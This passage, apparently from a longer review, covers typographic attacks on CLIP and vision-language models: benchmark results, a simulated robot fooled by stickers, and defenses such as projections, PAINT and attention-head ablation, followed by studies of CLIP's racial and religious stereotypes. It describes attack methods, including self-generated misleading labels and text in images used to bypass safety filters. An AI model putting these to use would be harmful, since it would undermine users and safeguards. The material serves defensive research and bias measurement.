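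Westerhoff and colleagues found no noticeable relationship between an encoder's number of parameters and its drop in accuracy. OpenAI's largest convolutional model, RN50x64, scored 32.0 percent, slightly less than RN50x4.

A model's ability to resolve small text may matter more than its size. OpenAI's ViT-B/32, which divides the picture into large patches, scored 60.8 percent, compared with 39.7 percent for ViT-B/16, which uses smaller ones. Increasing the resolution of ViT-L/14's input from 224 to 336 pixels on each side lowered its score from 40.1 to 33.9 percent. Larger sticky notes also lowered scores more across all 99 models. But patch size doesn't fully explain the results, because a very large LAION-2B model with small patches did better than most of the other models trained on that data.

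Westerhoff and colleagues report that OpenAI's transformers resisted the attacks better than its convolutional models, averaging 43.6 percent compared with 35.8 percent. Most of that gap comes from ViT-B/32. Without it, the transformers average 37.9 percent, so the results don't show that transformers are much safer.

SigLIP, which trains with a different loss, did better than CLIP. With the same training data, two SigLIP models averaged 75.8 percent and two CLIP models averaged 69.0 percent. SigLIP-2's Stroop results show that this advantage doesn't always hold.

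### Models that use CLIP's image encoder

Many vision-language models use a CLIP encoder to process pictures and a language model to write the answer. Qraitem, Tasnim and colleagues (2024) introduced an early test of such models in *Vision-LLMs Can Fool Themselves with Self-Generated Typographic Attacks*. They asked a model which class it was most likely to confuse with the correct one, then used that class's name as the attack text. This worked better than choosing a false label at random, so tests with random words may underestimate what a determined attacker could do. Hufe and colleagues note that text in images can help bypass some models' safety filters.

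The versions of LLaVA in SCAM all use OpenAI's ViT-L/14 encoder at the higher resolution. On its own, this encoder scored 33.9 percent. The table shows how accuracy changed when LLaVA used it with language models of different sizes:

| Model | Writing covered | Writing visible |
|---|---|---|
| LLaVA-1.6 7B | 97.5% | 58.4% |
| LLaVA-1.6 13B | 98.9% | 58.0% |
| LLaVA-1.6 34B | 99.0% | 84.9% |

All three models use the same encoder, so the 34B model must be getting its better answers from information that the encoder provides but zero-shot classification doesn't use well. The word on the note therefore doesn't erase the object from the encoder's output. However, the three models use different language models, and size may not be the only difference that matters. The 90-billion-parameter Llama 3.2 Vision scored 71.0 percent, well below the smaller LLaVA.

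Westerhoff and colleagues suspected that LLaVA inherits its weakness from the encoder, so they trained a version with an encoder that had scored 74.8 percent on its own. The new version scored 45.5 percent under attack, compared with 54.7 percent for the original LLaVA-1.5 7B. It also did worse when they covered the writing. They tried only one alternative encoder, with one small language model and no tuning, so better encoders may still help. But the result shows that a model can remain vulnerable even with an encoder that resists attacks better on its own.

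The best commercial models in the test were much harder to fool. GPT-4o scored 96.8 percent and Claude Sonnet 4 scored 91.1 percent. Both date from 2024 or 2025, and newer models may do better. A short handwritten word is a simple attack, and a model that resists it may still be misled by text designed for that purpose.

### Whether a better prompt helps

Zero-shot CLIP can sometimes distinguish the object from the writing if the captions mention both. *Unveiling Typographic Deceptions* (2024) describes a picture of a stingray with the words "tape player" on it. CLIP classified it correctly when both captions, one for a stingray and one for a tape player, included the phrase "with the word 'tape player' written on it". The captions then differed only in the object they named. With such captions, CLIP could almost avoid the attacks.

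This is further evidence that the embedding still contains information about the object, but the remedy is limited because the user has to know what the text says before writing the captions. That usually requires a person or a separate program to read the image.

Instructions might help vision-language models more, because these models can process the question together with the picture. *Unveiling Typographic Deceptions* reports that more informative prompts also made LLaVA less vulnerable. But the results barely changed when Westerhoff and colleagues added "Do not get fooled by typographic attacks" to their prompt, a general warning with no guidance on how to separate the word from the object.

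Telling a model to ignore written text can make it less accurate. Teker and colleagues tested Qwen2-VL-7B on images where the written word conflicted with the ink color. The model was right 31.1 percent of the time when told to ignore the word and name only the ink color, and 60.0 percent of the time when a shorter prompt just asked for the ink color. Across nine other versions of the prompt, accuracy ranged from 24 to 97 percent. The researchers suggest that mentioning the word may draw the model's attention to it. Because accuracy varies so much with wording, a single prompt is a poor measure of how vulnerable such a model is in general.

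### A household robot

A wrong label can have physical consequences when a robot acts on it. In *Not What You Asked For*, Iranmanesh and Liu (2026) tested this with a simulated robot that had to find an object in a home and carry it somewhere else. In each trial, they placed a sticker with the object's name, such as "cup", closer to the robot's starting point than the object itself.

The robot used CLIP to compare each thing it detected with the name of the object it was looking for. It identified a thing as the target if the similarity was at least 0.28. Without stickers, targets scored 0.28 to 0.30 and other objects scored 0.17 to 0.25. But a sticker with the target's name could score as high as the target itself. Raising the threshold enough to reject the sticker would have made the robot reject the real object too.

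The robot picked up the wrong object in 40 of 59 trials (67.8 percent). It took the sticker in 37 of these and a knife in front of the sticker in the other three. In those three trials, the part of the image that CLIP processed included both the knife and the text behind it.

One misreading was enough because the robot stored the label in a three-dimensional map of the home. It sometimes saw the sticker, explored elsewhere for several seconds, then returned to the mapped location. It didn't check the object again before picking it up. A second check might not have helped much, since the sticker was still in view. In the 19 trials where the attack failed, the sticker never reached the threshold, which Iranmanesh and Liu attribute to the viewing angle, objects blocking the text, or poor visibility in the part of the image that CLIP processed.

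The success rate applies to a narrow set of conditions, because the robot was so unreliable that only 59 of the 1,199 trials were suitable for measuring the attack. In 49 of these, it failed to put the object down properly even without a sticker. As a result, only seven of the 40 successful attacks ended with the robot delivering the wrong object. Iranmanesh and Liu also report no trials with blank stickers, which would show how much of the effect came from the text.

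The researchers added CLIP to the robot themselves. The attack wouldn't have worked on the unmodified robot, because its original object detector doesn't respond to written words in this way. They argue that their design resembles other robots that use CLIP, and they confirmed that stickers can mislead one such system, EmbCLIP, in navigation tasks. They also cite a study of real robotic vehicles in which misleading signs succeeded more than 87 percent of the time, although the attackers in that study had optimized the signs' wording and appearance.

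## Separating written words from visual concepts

A word written on a sticky note can change how CLIP classifies an object without erasing information about the object from the image embedding. If information about the word occupies a separate part of the embedding, or reaches it through separate parts of the network, it should be possible to remove the word and keep the object. Researchers have looked for this separation in the final embedding and in the attention heads that contribute to it.

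### Projections that read or ignore text

Materzyńska and colleagues searched the 512-number embeddings of ViT-B/32 for directions that carry spelling. They left CLIP itself unchanged and trained a matrix to process its output. Each training example is a tuple with five parts:

- a photograph from ImageNet
- the typed name of its category
- a picture of an unrelated string of letters on a white background
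- the same string as typed text
- the photograph with the string written on it

Half of the strings were English words and half were random letters, so the matrix couldn't rely on vocabulary alone.

The tuple contains three pairs that match in what they show: the photograph and its category name, the altered photograph and the category name, and the two versions of the photograph. Three other pairs match in what they spell: the picture of the string and the typed string, the altered photograph and the typed string, and the altered photograph and the picture of the string. Each pair has a contrastive loss like CLIP's, which is low when its members have similar embeddings. If $L_{\text{see}}$ is the sum of the first three losses and $L_{\text{read}}$ the sum of the other three, the two training objectives are

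$$L_{\text{forget}}=L_{\text{see}}-L_{\text{read}}+\gamma\|I-WW^{\top}\|$$

$$L_{\text{spell}}=L_{\text{read}}-L_{\text{see}}+\gamma\|I-WW^{\top}\|$$

The matrix $W$ turns an embedding $u$ into a vector $Wu$ with fewer dimensions. The "forget to spell" version pulls together pairs that show the same thing and pushes apart pairs that spell the same thing. The "learn to spell" version does the opposite. In the final models, each version kept all three losses for the pairs it pulls together but only one for the pairs it pushes apart.

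The last term is zero when the rows of $W$ are perpendicular and have length 1. Such a matrix can rotate embeddings and drop dimensions, but it can't stretch some directions more than others. If it kept all 512 dimensions, it would only rotate the space and leave every cosine similarity the same, so it has to drop dimensions to remove anything.

In an invented example, an embedding has four dimensions, which represent a visible dog, a visible cat, the written word "dog" and the written word "cat". A photograph of a dog with "cat" written on it has the embedding (3, 0, 0, 4). The caption "dog" is (1, 0, 1, 0) and the caption "cat" is (0, 1, 0, 1). The photograph's dot product is 3 with "dog" and 4 with "cat", so it matches the wrong caption better. If $W$ keeps only the first two dimensions, the dot products become 3 and 0. In CLIP, the useful directions don't line up with single entries of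 the embedding, so training has to find the rotation.

The researchers varied the size of the spelling projection in steps of 32 and found that it matched pictures of nonsense strings to typed ones best with 64 dimensions. The forgetting projection worked best with 256. The table shows the accuracy of the final versions in percent:

| | ImageNet photographs | Same photographs with added words | Pictures of words matched to typed words |
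|---|---|---|---|
| CLIP | 56.7 | 33.0 | 76.3 |
| Forget to spell | 50.4 | 40.6 | 1.4 |
| Learn to spell | 0.2 | 0.1 | 91.9 |

The spelling projection recognizes written words better than CLIP does but recognizes almost no objects. The forgetting projection still recognizes about half of the photographs, though it can barely recognize written words. Without the orthogonality term, its accuracy on unaltered photographs fell to 12.9 percent.

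As a defense, the forgetting projection raises accuracy by 7.6 points on photographs with added words but lowers it by 6.3 points on the rest. On this test, it therefore improves overall accuracy only if more than about 46 percent of the images carry misleading text. It did much better on 180 photographs of 20 objects with eight different attack words, raising accuracy from 49.4 to 77.2 percent. Because the training images contained only digital text, this result also shows that the projection works on real notes.

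Materzyńska and colleagues also used the projections to guide an image generator, which adjusts a picture until its embedding matches a prompt. Text-recognition software found at least two letters of the prompt in the pictures about 55 percentage points more often with the spelling projection than with the forgetting one. Some pictures made with the forgetting projection still had a texture resembling writing.

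### Earlier defenses

Ilharco, Wortsman and colleagues (2022), in *Patching open-vocabulary models by interpolating weights*, changed the model itself. Their method, PAINT, first trains CLIP further on photographs with false labels written on them. It then mixes the old weights with the new ones:

$$\theta_{\text{patched}}=(1-\alpha)\,\theta_{\text{old}}+\alpha\,\theta_{\text{new}}$$

A small $\alpha$ keeps the model close to the original and limits how much it forgets. The researchers choose the $\alpha$ that works best on a mixture of the new task and an old one. PAINT raised the accuracy of ViT-L/14 by 41 points on 110 photographs of objects with notes attached, and lowered its ImageNet accuracy by less than one point.

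Azuma and Matsui (2023), in *Defense-Prefix for Preventing Typographic Attacks on CLIP*, changed only the captions. They trained a single artificial word placed directly before the class name, as in "a photo of a [learned word] dog". One loss trains the word to produce correct answers on images with false labels, and another keeps the answers on ordinary images close to CLIP's own. As with the phrases in the Stroop test, adding the same vector to every caption's embedding would hardly affect which caption CLIP chooses, so the learned word must change how the text encoder represents the name that follows.

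Azuma and Matsui compared the three methods on ViT-B/32. These are average accuracies in percent, with ten datasets in each of the first two columns and three in the last:

| | Ordinary images | Added digital text | Photographs with real labels |
|---|---|---|---|
| CLIP | 61.6 | 34.6 | 46.8 |
| Forget to spell | 49.5 | 37.4 | 63.6 |
| PAINT | 59.6 | 49.9 | 55.0 |
| Defense-Prefix | 60.9 | 44.2 | 64.5 |

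The projection lost 12 points on ordinary images, about twice as much as on ImageNet alone. Its training photographs all came from ImageNet, so it may have discarded directions needed for other kinds of images. PAINT did best on digital text, which it had trained on, but gained much less on real labels.

A later defense used sparse autoencoders to split CLIP's activations into components that researchers can turn up or down. *Steering CLIP's vision transformer with sparse autoencoders* (2025) found that 10 to 15 percent of the components in deeper layers could steer the model, and used these components to defend against typographic attacks.

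### Where written words reach the class token

These defenses can work without showing how text gets into the embedding. To find out how it does, Hufe and colleagues studied five transformers from OpenCLIP, a family of openly released CLIP models. They wrote a false label at a random position on each photograph in ImageNet-100, a 100-category subset of ImageNet. At every layer, they trained two linear probes on the class token, one to predict the object and the other to predict the written label.

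Information about the object built up gradually. The written label was hard to recover in the early layers, then abruptly became readable in the second half of the network. By the last layer, the label probe was more than 99 percent accurate in every model. Accuracy tended to rise after attention layers and fall after the MLPs, so the researchers concentrated on the attention heads.

To find heads that attend to text, they took 10,000 photographs with little writing in them and added text along the bottom, over the lowest two rows of patches. The typographic attention score of head $h$ is

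$$T_h=\sum_{x}\frac{\sum_{t\in\text{text}}A_{h,t}(x)}{\sum_{t}A_{h,t}(x)}$$

Here $A_{h,t}(x)$ is the attention weight from the class token to patch $t$ of image $x$. The denominator sums over all patches but excludes the class token's attention to itself. If a head places 0.3 of its attention on text patches, 0.1 on other patches and 0.6 on the class token, that image adds 0.3/0.4 = 0.75 to the head's score. In a 14 by 14 grid, a head that attended evenly to all patches would get 0.14 per image. A few heads in ViT-B, all in the second half of the network, scored more than two standard deviations above the mean, and the label became readable only after the layers containing them.

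The highest-scoring head in ViT-B seems to become active when an image contains writing. It attended more to the patches when writing was present and more to the class token when it wasn't. Some of the original ImageNet photographs also produced high values, and these turned out to contain watermarks or copyright notices.

To make the attacks stronger or weaker, Hufe and colleagues replaced the attention pattern of the selected heads with

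$$A^{\alpha}=\left[\alpha,\;\frac{1-\alpha}{\|A^*\|}A^*\right]$$

where $\alpha$ is the weight on the class token and $A^*$ lists the weights on the patches, rescaled so that everything sums to 1. Raising $\alpha$ weakened the attacks, because less information flowed from the patches through these heads.

The encoder may represent the text before that information reaches the class token. *Seeing Through Circuits* (2026) traces the pathways behind typographic attacks and changes the activity along them. This cut the share of successful attacks from 39.1 to 2.8 percent for large text and from 39.4 to 1.6 percent for small text. Changes in early layers also reduced the share of successful attacks. Hufe and colleagues' probes examined only the class token, so their results fit this finding if the patches carry information about the letters before the later heads pass it to the class token.

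### Removing the heads

Dyslexify, the defense that Hufe and colleagues built on these findings, switches heads off one at a time:

1. Rank all the heads by typographic attention score.
2. Take the next head on the list and set its contribution to the class token to zero, along with those already removed. Leave its effect on the patches alone.
3. If accuracy on images with false labels doesn't improve, restore the head and skip it. Stop after ten skips in a row.
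4. If accuracy on ordinary images is now at least one percentage point below the original model's, restore the head and stop.
5. Otherwise, leave the head off and return to step 2.

The procedure removed at most about a tenth of a model's heads. The table shows percentage accuracy on ImageNet-100 images with added text. The last column gives results for a much simpler defense, in which software detects and blurs the text in each image.

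| Model | Heads removed | Original model | Dyslexify | Blurred text |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ViT-B | 8 of 144 | 46.9 | 66.8 | 68.5 |
| ViT-L | 29 of 288 | 51.9 | 72.2 | 75.1 |
| ViT-H | 24 of 384 | 54.1 | 75.3 | 80.0 |
| ViT-G | 29 of 480 | 46.7 | 68.8 | 79.6 |
| ViT-bigG | 26 of 576 | 61.9 | 78.6 | 80.8 |

ViT-G gained the most, 22.06 points, and no model lost a full point on ordinary ImageNet-100 images. But ViT-L lost 1.2 points on a food dataset and 1.7 on a dataset of aircraft types.

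Blurring the text did better than Dyslexify for every model and changed accuracy on ordinary images by no more than 0.3 points. It is probably the better starting point for anyone who only wants a more robust classifier and can run a text detector on every image. Dyslexify has the advantage of not slowing the model down.

Removing attention heads also worked on WhyLesionCLIP, a medical model that classifies skin lesions. On one set of melanoma images, false labels lowered accuracy from 84.1 to 62.1 percent, and removing the heads raised it to 81.4 percent.

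### Two methods from 2026

Dyslexify needs labeled images to check each attention head, and its score measures only where the head attends. A head might attend to an image patch containing text but pass on other information. Two papers by the same team at the University of Virginia try to address both problems.

In July 2026, Liu, Ye and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Robustness against Typographic Attack with Training-free Concept Localization*, described a method that uses random directions. The value vector $v_j$ is what a head can pass on from patch $j$. For a random direction $u$, the patch carries an amount $V_j=v_j\cdot u$, and the head delivers $F=\sum_j A_jV_j$ to the class token. The attention weights come from a softmax over scores $s_j$, so the effect of a slightly higher score for patch $j$ is

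$$\frac{\partial F}{\partial s_j}=\sum_k\frac{\partial A_k}{\partial s_j}V_k=A_jV_j-A_j\sum_kA_kV_k=A_j(V_j-F)$$

A patch gets a high value only if the head attends to it and it carries more of $u$ than the weighted average. Suppose three patches have attention weights of 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2 and carry 4, 3 and 0 units of $u$. The weighted average $F$ is 2.9, and the three values are 0.55, 0.03 and −0.58. The method sets negative values to zero, then averages the values separately for patches with and without text. If only the first patch contains text, the averages are 0.55 and 0.015, and the text attribution score is 0.55/(0.55 + 0.015) = 0.97.

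Liu and colleagues average this score over many images and 16 random directions for each dimension of the head's output. They score only heads in the last fifth of the layers, and pick those whose average is more than about one standard deviation above the mean for their layer. In these heads, they set $\alpha$ to 1, so the class token receives nothing from the patches. The search needs 1,280 images with added text but no category labels, and took between 7.5 and 45.7 seconds per model.

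The researchers argue that random directions can reveal something about reading because some will line up with a real concept by chance. If one direction in 100 did, 299 directions would give a 95 percent chance of including at least one. But the final score averages over all the directions, including those that match no concept, so this argument doesn't fully explain why the method works. Better evidence for the method is that accuracy varied little when the researchers repeated the search with different random directions.

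The second method came in November. Liu, Ye and colleagues (2026), in *Label-Free Localization and Test-Time Suppression of CLIP's Typographic Circuits*, replaced the random directions with learned ones. They trained a sparse transcoder, which resembles a sparse autoencoder but predicts a layer's output instead of rebuilding its input. Each component draws on only one head. CLIP's weights stay fixed, but the transcoder needs 30 rounds of training on samples of ImageNet.

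Learned components make a second score possible. The clarity score is the average cosine similarity between the images that most activate a component:

$$CS=\frac{1}{N(N-1)}\sum_{i\neq j}\cos(u_i,u_j)$$

where $u_1,\dots,u_N$ are the embeddings of those images. A component for mallards has a high score because its images all show ducks. One for lettering has a low score, since book covers, product labels and watermarked photographs have little else in common. Heads whose components have unusually low scores are therefore likely to handle text, and the researchers can find them without adding text to any image.

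The November method produced the largest gain in either paper, 46.9 points, on ViT-H/14 with heads chosen by clarity score. Accuracy on the sticky-note photographs collected by Materzyńska and colleagues rose from 39.4 to 86.2 percent. The July paper reports a rise from 46.1 to 82.2 percent for the same model and photographs. The starting accuracies differ, so the test can't have been run the same way in both papers, and part of the difference in gains comes from the November paper's lower starting point.

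Two other tests allow a fairer comparison, because the average accuracy of the unchanged models is the same in both papers. One uses RTA-100, Azuma and Matsui's set of 1,000 images with false labels. The other uses ImageNet-100 photographs to which an image-editing model added neon signs, billboards and other lettering. The table shows averages over five models, in percent. All the figures except those for the July method come from the November paper.

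| | RTA-100 | Edited ImageNet-100 | Ordinary ImageNet-100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unchanged | 55.1 | 57.7 | 81.5 |
| Defense-Prefix | 63.6 | 70.1 | 81.4 |
| Dyslexify | 66.1 | 71.4 | 81.3 |
| July method | 71.7 | 77.0 | 81.0 |
| November, text attribution | 70.8 | 76.7 | 81.1 |
| November, clarity | 69.9 | 75.3 | 80.5 |
| November, clarity with gating | 67.7 | 74.8 | 81.4 |

On these tests, the slower and more complicated November method was no more accurate than the July one. The November method's main practical advantage is gating, which switches a head off only when the head's output for an image is unusually strong compared with its output for images without text. ViT-bigG lost 3.3 points on ordinary images when the heads chosen by clarity score were always off, but only 0.4 with gating.

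The November paper also has better controls. The researchers removed 20 random sets of late heads from each model, each set as large as the one chosen by clarity score. On average, this changed accuracy on the edited images by −5.1 to +7.9 points, depending on the model, and lowered accuracy on ordinary images by 4 to 12 points. Removing the chosen heads worked better than removing even the best random set in every model, though only by 0.2 points in ViT-bigG.

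Both methods helped much less in large vision-language models. In the July paper, the average improvement on questions about images with misleading text ranged from almost nothing for InternVL3.5-14B to 1.7 points for Gemma3-4B. In the November paper, switching off random heads in Gemma3-12B worked about as well as switching off the chosen ones, except on the hardest questions. These models pass information from all the image patches to the language model, so the text can still reach it by many other routes. Hufe and colleagues expect the same problem for Dyslexify, which protects only the class token.

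Methods that edit an encoder also require access to its weights, which companies often don't provide. *QuISE* (2026) describes a defense that changes the image instead. It finds text that influences the answer and makes two versions of the image, each replacing that text with different words unrelated to the question or the image. It changes the original answer only if the model gives the same answer for both versions.

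### The cost of not reading

Some tasks depend entirely on reading. Two medicine bottles may differ only in their labels, and finding a particular book depends on the title on its cover. A model that ignores writing fails at such tasks even when nobody is attacking it.

Hufe and colleagues measured this loss in reading accuracy on IIIT5K, a collection of words cropped from photographs. CLIP had to choose the right word from a list. With the shorter lists, Dyslexify lowered ViT-B's accuracy from 55.5 to 25.0 percent and ViT-bigG's from 74.8 to 54.5 percent. Across all models and both list lengths, accuracy fell by about 8 to 30 percentage points. The researchers recommend the edited models only where the risk of misleading text outweighs the value of reading.

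Ordinary accuracy scores don't show this loss of reading ability. The drop of less than one point was on ImageNet-100, where the categories are objects and animals that a model can usually recognize without reading. The November paper doesn't measure how well its edited models read. Gating probably wouldn't help much, since it switches the heads off when they respond strongly to an image, as they tend to when the image contains writing.

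A developer could keep both abilities by running the encoder twice, once with the heads on and once with them off, and using whichever result suits the task. A disagreement between the two results would be a sign that text had influenced the answer. This would double the computation for each image, and someone would still have to decide which answer to trust, because letters that help identify a stop sign may be an attack when they appear on a sticker.

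### Whether reading and seeing are separate

The two projections are good evidence that the final embedding holds spelling and visual content in largely different directions. The spelling projection keeps the ability to read but loses almost all ability to recognize objects, and the forgetting projection does roughly the reverse. The forgetting projection's lower accuracy on ordinary photographs may reflect some overlap between these directions, or the projection may be discarding too much, since it removes 256 of the 512 dimensions, four times as many as the spelling projection needs.

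The evidence from attention heads needs more careful interpretation because Dyslexify stops selecting heads before ordinary accuracy falls by a full point. The small loss of accuracy is therefore partly a result of how it chooses heads, since it would never select a head that was essential for both reading and seeing. The procedure does show that removing a small set of heads can eliminate much of a model's response to written words while barely affecting object recognition. Removing random heads harms the model, so late heads are unlikely to be dispensable in general. But the edited models can still read many words, so text must also reach the class token by other routes.

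The heads seem to respond to anything that looks like writing, whether or not it spells a word. Liu and colleagues replaced the added words with scrambled letter shapes and ranked the heads again. The new ranking's correlation with the old one was 0.98 in ViT-B/16 and 0.79 in ViT-H/14. In ViT-B/16, even a blank border gave a fairly good ranking, so some of its "text" heads may partly respond to the edges of the picture, where the added text always appeared.

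This is compatible with neurons that respond to both a thing and its name, because a neuron in a later layer can combine information from several attention heads. One head might carry evidence of a red and blue costume and another the letters of "spider", and the same neuron could respond to either. Switching off the second head would remove one of the neuron's inputs, but the neuron would still respond to the costume.

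In RN50x4, where Goh and colleagues found most of their examples, units in the last convolutional layer already respond to both photographs and words, so the network must combine information from the two by that layer. Its only attention heads come later, in the pooling step, so results about heads in the middle of a transformer don't carry over to networks like this.

A direct test would start with a transformer neuron that responds, at the class token, to both photographs of spiders and pictures of the word "spider". Researchers would switch off the text heads in earlier layers and measure both responses again. If only the response to the word disappeared, the visual and written information must have reached the neuron separately. If both responses weakened, the two kinds of information had begun to mix before they reached the neuron.

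## Stereotyped and offensive associations

CLIP learned from captions that people wrote online and picked up some of their prejudices. Goh and colleagues found neurons that connect ethnic or religious groups with terrorism, illegal immigration or animals. Other researchers have found similar associations in CLIP's embeddings and in the labels it gives to photographs of people. These findings come from different models and methods, so a neuron in one model doesn't necessarily explain a wrong label in another.

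### Neurons that connect groups with threats or animals

OpenAI singled out three units in RN50x4. Unit 1895 responds to the Middle East and is also associated with terrorism. Unit 395, an immigration neuron, responds to Latin America. Unit 1257 responds to both dark-skinned people and gorillas, which recalls a 2015 incident in which Google's photo app labeled two Black friends as gorillas.

Goh and colleagues describe what is probably the first of these units in more detail. It responds to pictures of the words "Terrorism", "Attack", "Horror" and "Afraid", and also to "Islam", "Allah" and "Muslim". They also found that the neurons that respond to Russia on a map, when added together, respond strongly to Pepe the Frog, a cartoon used as a white nationalist symbol in the United States. Goh and colleagues doubt that Russians would see it as a symbol of their country, so CLIP seems to have learned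 an American view of Russia.

One neuron's response to two subjects could be a coincidence, so Goh and colleagues also compared the image-based word embeddings described earlier, which draw on the whole layer. "Terrorist" and "Muslims" had a cosine similarity of 0.52, the highest they saw for any word that doesn't contain "terror". The association therefore doesn't depend on a single neuron. But both inputs were pictures of words, so the result doesn't show that CLIP connects photographs of Muslims with terrorism.

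Some of the emotion equations also include neurons for groups of people. "Accepted" includes an LGBT neuron, "confident" an overweight neuron, and "pressured" a neuron for Asian culture. The LGBT neuron responds to the Pride flag, rainbows and words such as "LGBT". If its weight in the equation is positive, a rainbow flag would make a picture match "I am feeling accepted" more closely, whatever the people in the picture feel. Goh and colleagues saw no evidence that CLIP infers anyone's sexual orientation from their face.

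### Why a sensitive neuron need not cause biased output

Other neurons in CLIP relate to age, gender, religion, disability, pregnancy and parenthood. Goh and colleagues see them as a warning sign, but point out that they don't necessarily make a network prejudiced and might even help. They give the example of a "toxic" neuron that responds to hate speech and sexual content, which could help CLIP match a hateful image with a caption that refutes it, since such a caption has to mention the same subject.

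Unit 1257 is more worrying. If it responds equally to a dark-skinned person and a gorilla, its activation can't help a classifier tell them apart, and the decision depends on other neurons. Those neurons would probably be enough in a clear portrait, but their responses might be weak in a dark or blurry photograph. OpenAI doesn't report testing this. One could switch the unit off, or raise its activation, and see whether the number of offensive mistakes changes.

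A model can also be biased without having any neuron that looks suspicious. CLIP recognizes San Francisco and most people through combinations of many neurons, and it could represent a stereotype the same way. Goh and colleagues warn that researchers may not think to look for some biases, such as treating parents differently when a child's drawing is in the background. Searching for neurons can suggest what to test, but measuring bias requires looking at the embeddings and the output.

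### Measuring associations in the embedding space

Psychologists study implicit associations by measuring how easily people pair faces with words. Researchers have adapted the idea to embeddings. The embedding association test compares two groups of photographs, $X$ and $Y$, with two sets of words, $A$ and $B$. For each photograph $x$, it calculates how much closer the photograph is to the first set of words than to the second:

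$$s(x)=\mathrm{mean}_{a\in A}\cos(x,a)-\mathrm{mean}_{b\in B}\cos(x,b)$$

The effect size is the difference between the two groups' averages, divided by the standard deviation $\sigma$ of $s$:

$$d=\frac{\mathrm{mean}_{x\in X}\,s(x)-\mathrm{mean}_{y\in Y}\,s(y)}{\sigma}$$

By convention, 0.2 is a small effect, 0.5 a medium one and 0.8 a large one. A version for a single phrase $t$ compares its average similarity to each group of photographs:

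$$d(t)=\frac{\mathrm{mean}_{x\in X}\cos(x,t)-\mathrm{mean}_{y\in Y}\cos(y,t)}{\sigma}$$

where $\sigma$ is the standard deviation of the similarities.

In *American == White in Multimodal Language-and-Image AI*, Wolfe and Caliskan (2022) used both versions on CLIP's ViT-B/32 model. Their photographs came from the Chicago Face Database, which has pictures of 597 people recruited in the United States, all facing the camera and wearing the same gray T-shirt. The first row of the table compares eight words for an in-group, such as "we", "our" and "familiar", with eight for an out-group, such as "they", "their" and "other". Each remaining row uses one phrase. Positive numbers mean a stronger association with White people.

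| Words or phrase | White vs. Asian | White vs. Black | White vs. Latina/o |
|---|---|---|---|
| "We" words over "they" words | 0.46 | −0.01 | 0.45 |
| "someone who is patriotic" | 0.28 | 0.52 | 0.62 |
| "someone who is an immigrant to America" | −1.19 | −0.22 | −1.41 |
| "someone who treats people of all races and backgrounds equally" | −1.31 | −1.96 | −0.37 |

The −0.01 is not statistically significant. The other results largely match earlier findings about American attitudes, including the unflattering view of White people in the last row. CLIP seems to have learned a set of stereotypes rather than a general preference for one group. But three of the rows each depend on a single phrase, and Wolfe and Caliskan acknowledge that different wording can change the result.

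Effect sizes don't measure the absolute difference in similarity. If the standard deviation is 0.01, an average difference of 0.01 gives an effect size of 1. CLIP multiplies cosine similarities by about 100, so even a difference of 0.01 between two captions changes the odds by a factor of 2.7.

The average doesn't have to be removed before the association test, because a constant added to every similarity cancels out. But a few directions with a large spread can still dominate the result. *Calibrating WEAT Against Anisotropy* (2026) proposes whitening the embeddings first, which gives every direction the same spread.

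Some associations reflect real differences. Wolfe and Caliskan ranked the photographs by how well they matched "a photo of someone who lives in the state of" each US state. The racial mix of CLIP's top matches followed census figures quite closely, with an $R^2$ of 0.74, so the figures account for 74 percent of the variation. However, Black and Asian people generally made up a larger share of CLIP's matches than of each state's population. CLIP can therefore underrepresent a country's majority when matching people to places and still associate being American with that majority by default.

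The same association appeared when CLIP guided an image generator. Wolfe and Caliskan had the generator adjust each photograph to match "an American person". Forehead skin became up to 35 percent brighter for Black people, 20.4 percent for Latina/o people and 13 percent for Asian people. It also became 15.7 percent brighter for White people, so the generator may brighten faces for other reasons. A neutral prompt such as "a person" would have helped to show how much of the change came from the word "American".

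More recent models differ in which countries they connect with a group. *Cultural Awareness in Vision-Language Models* (2025) found that models often linked White people with Western countries. Among the CLIP-related models, LaCLIP linked "honest" White people most strongly with the United States, but ALIP linked them most strongly with Argentina.

### Tests with offensive labels

OpenAI tested CLIP's behavior more directly by including offensive labels in a classification task. *Learning Transferable Visual Models From Natural Language Supervision* and *Evaluating CLIP* (Agarwal, Krueger and colleagues, 2021) both report the experiment. ViT-L/14 classified 10,000 photographs from FairFace, a dataset designed to balance race, gender and age. The available labels were 14 ordinary ones, one for men and one for women in each of seven racial categories, and seven offensive ones: "animal", "gorilla",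 "chimpanzee", "orangutan", "thief", "criminal" and "suspicious person". The table shows the percentage of photographs that received an offensive label.

| FairFace category | Crime-related | Non-human |
|---|---|---|
| Black | 16.4 | 14.4 |
| White | 24.9 | 5.5 |
| Indian | 24.4 | 7.6 |
| Middle Eastern | 19.7 | 2.0 |
| Latino | 10.8 | 3.7 |
| Southeast Asian | 4.4 | 1.9 |
| East Asian | 1.3 | 0.0 |

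CLIP assigned offensive labels to Black, White and Indian people about equally often, in 30 to 32 percent of photographs, but it assigned non-human labels to Black people almost twice as often as to any other group. It assigned crime-related labels to 16.5 percent of photographs of men and 9.8 percent of photographs of women.

CLIP may give White people crime-related labels at a high rate because ordinary labels such as "White man" match White faces rather weakly, so an offensive label can more easily score higher. When CLIP had to name a person's race, it was right for 58.3 percent of White people and 91.3 percent of everyone else. *Markedness in Visual Semantic AI* (Wolfe and Caliskan, 2022) found a related pattern. Given the choice between "a photo of a person" and a label naming a race, CLIP chose "person" for 47.9 percent of White people and for at most 5.0 percent of people in the Black,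 Indian, Latino, East Asian and Southeast Asian categories. People who write captions probably mention race less often when the person is White, which would explain the weak match.

Age mattered too. Children were the most likely to receive an offensive label, probably because all the ordinary labels described adults. Adding the label "child" changed the results considerably:

| Age | Offensive labels | With "child" added |
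|---|---|---|
| 3–9 | 35.0% | 4.3% |
| 10–19 | 29.5% | 14.7% |
| 20–29 | 16.3% | 15.0% |
| 30–39 | 13.9% | 13.4% |

Adding the label "child" doesn't change CLIP's existing associations. Suppose a photograph of a boy has a similarity of 0.20 with a label for men and 0.21 with "suspicious person". With only these two labels and similarities multiplied by 100, "suspicious person" gets a probability of 73 percent. If "child" has a similarity of 0.25, adding it lowers that probability to 2 percent, but the similarity with "suspicious person" is still 0.21. The association would still affect a search of a photo collection for "suspicious person", because the search ranks pictures by their similarity to that phrase alone.

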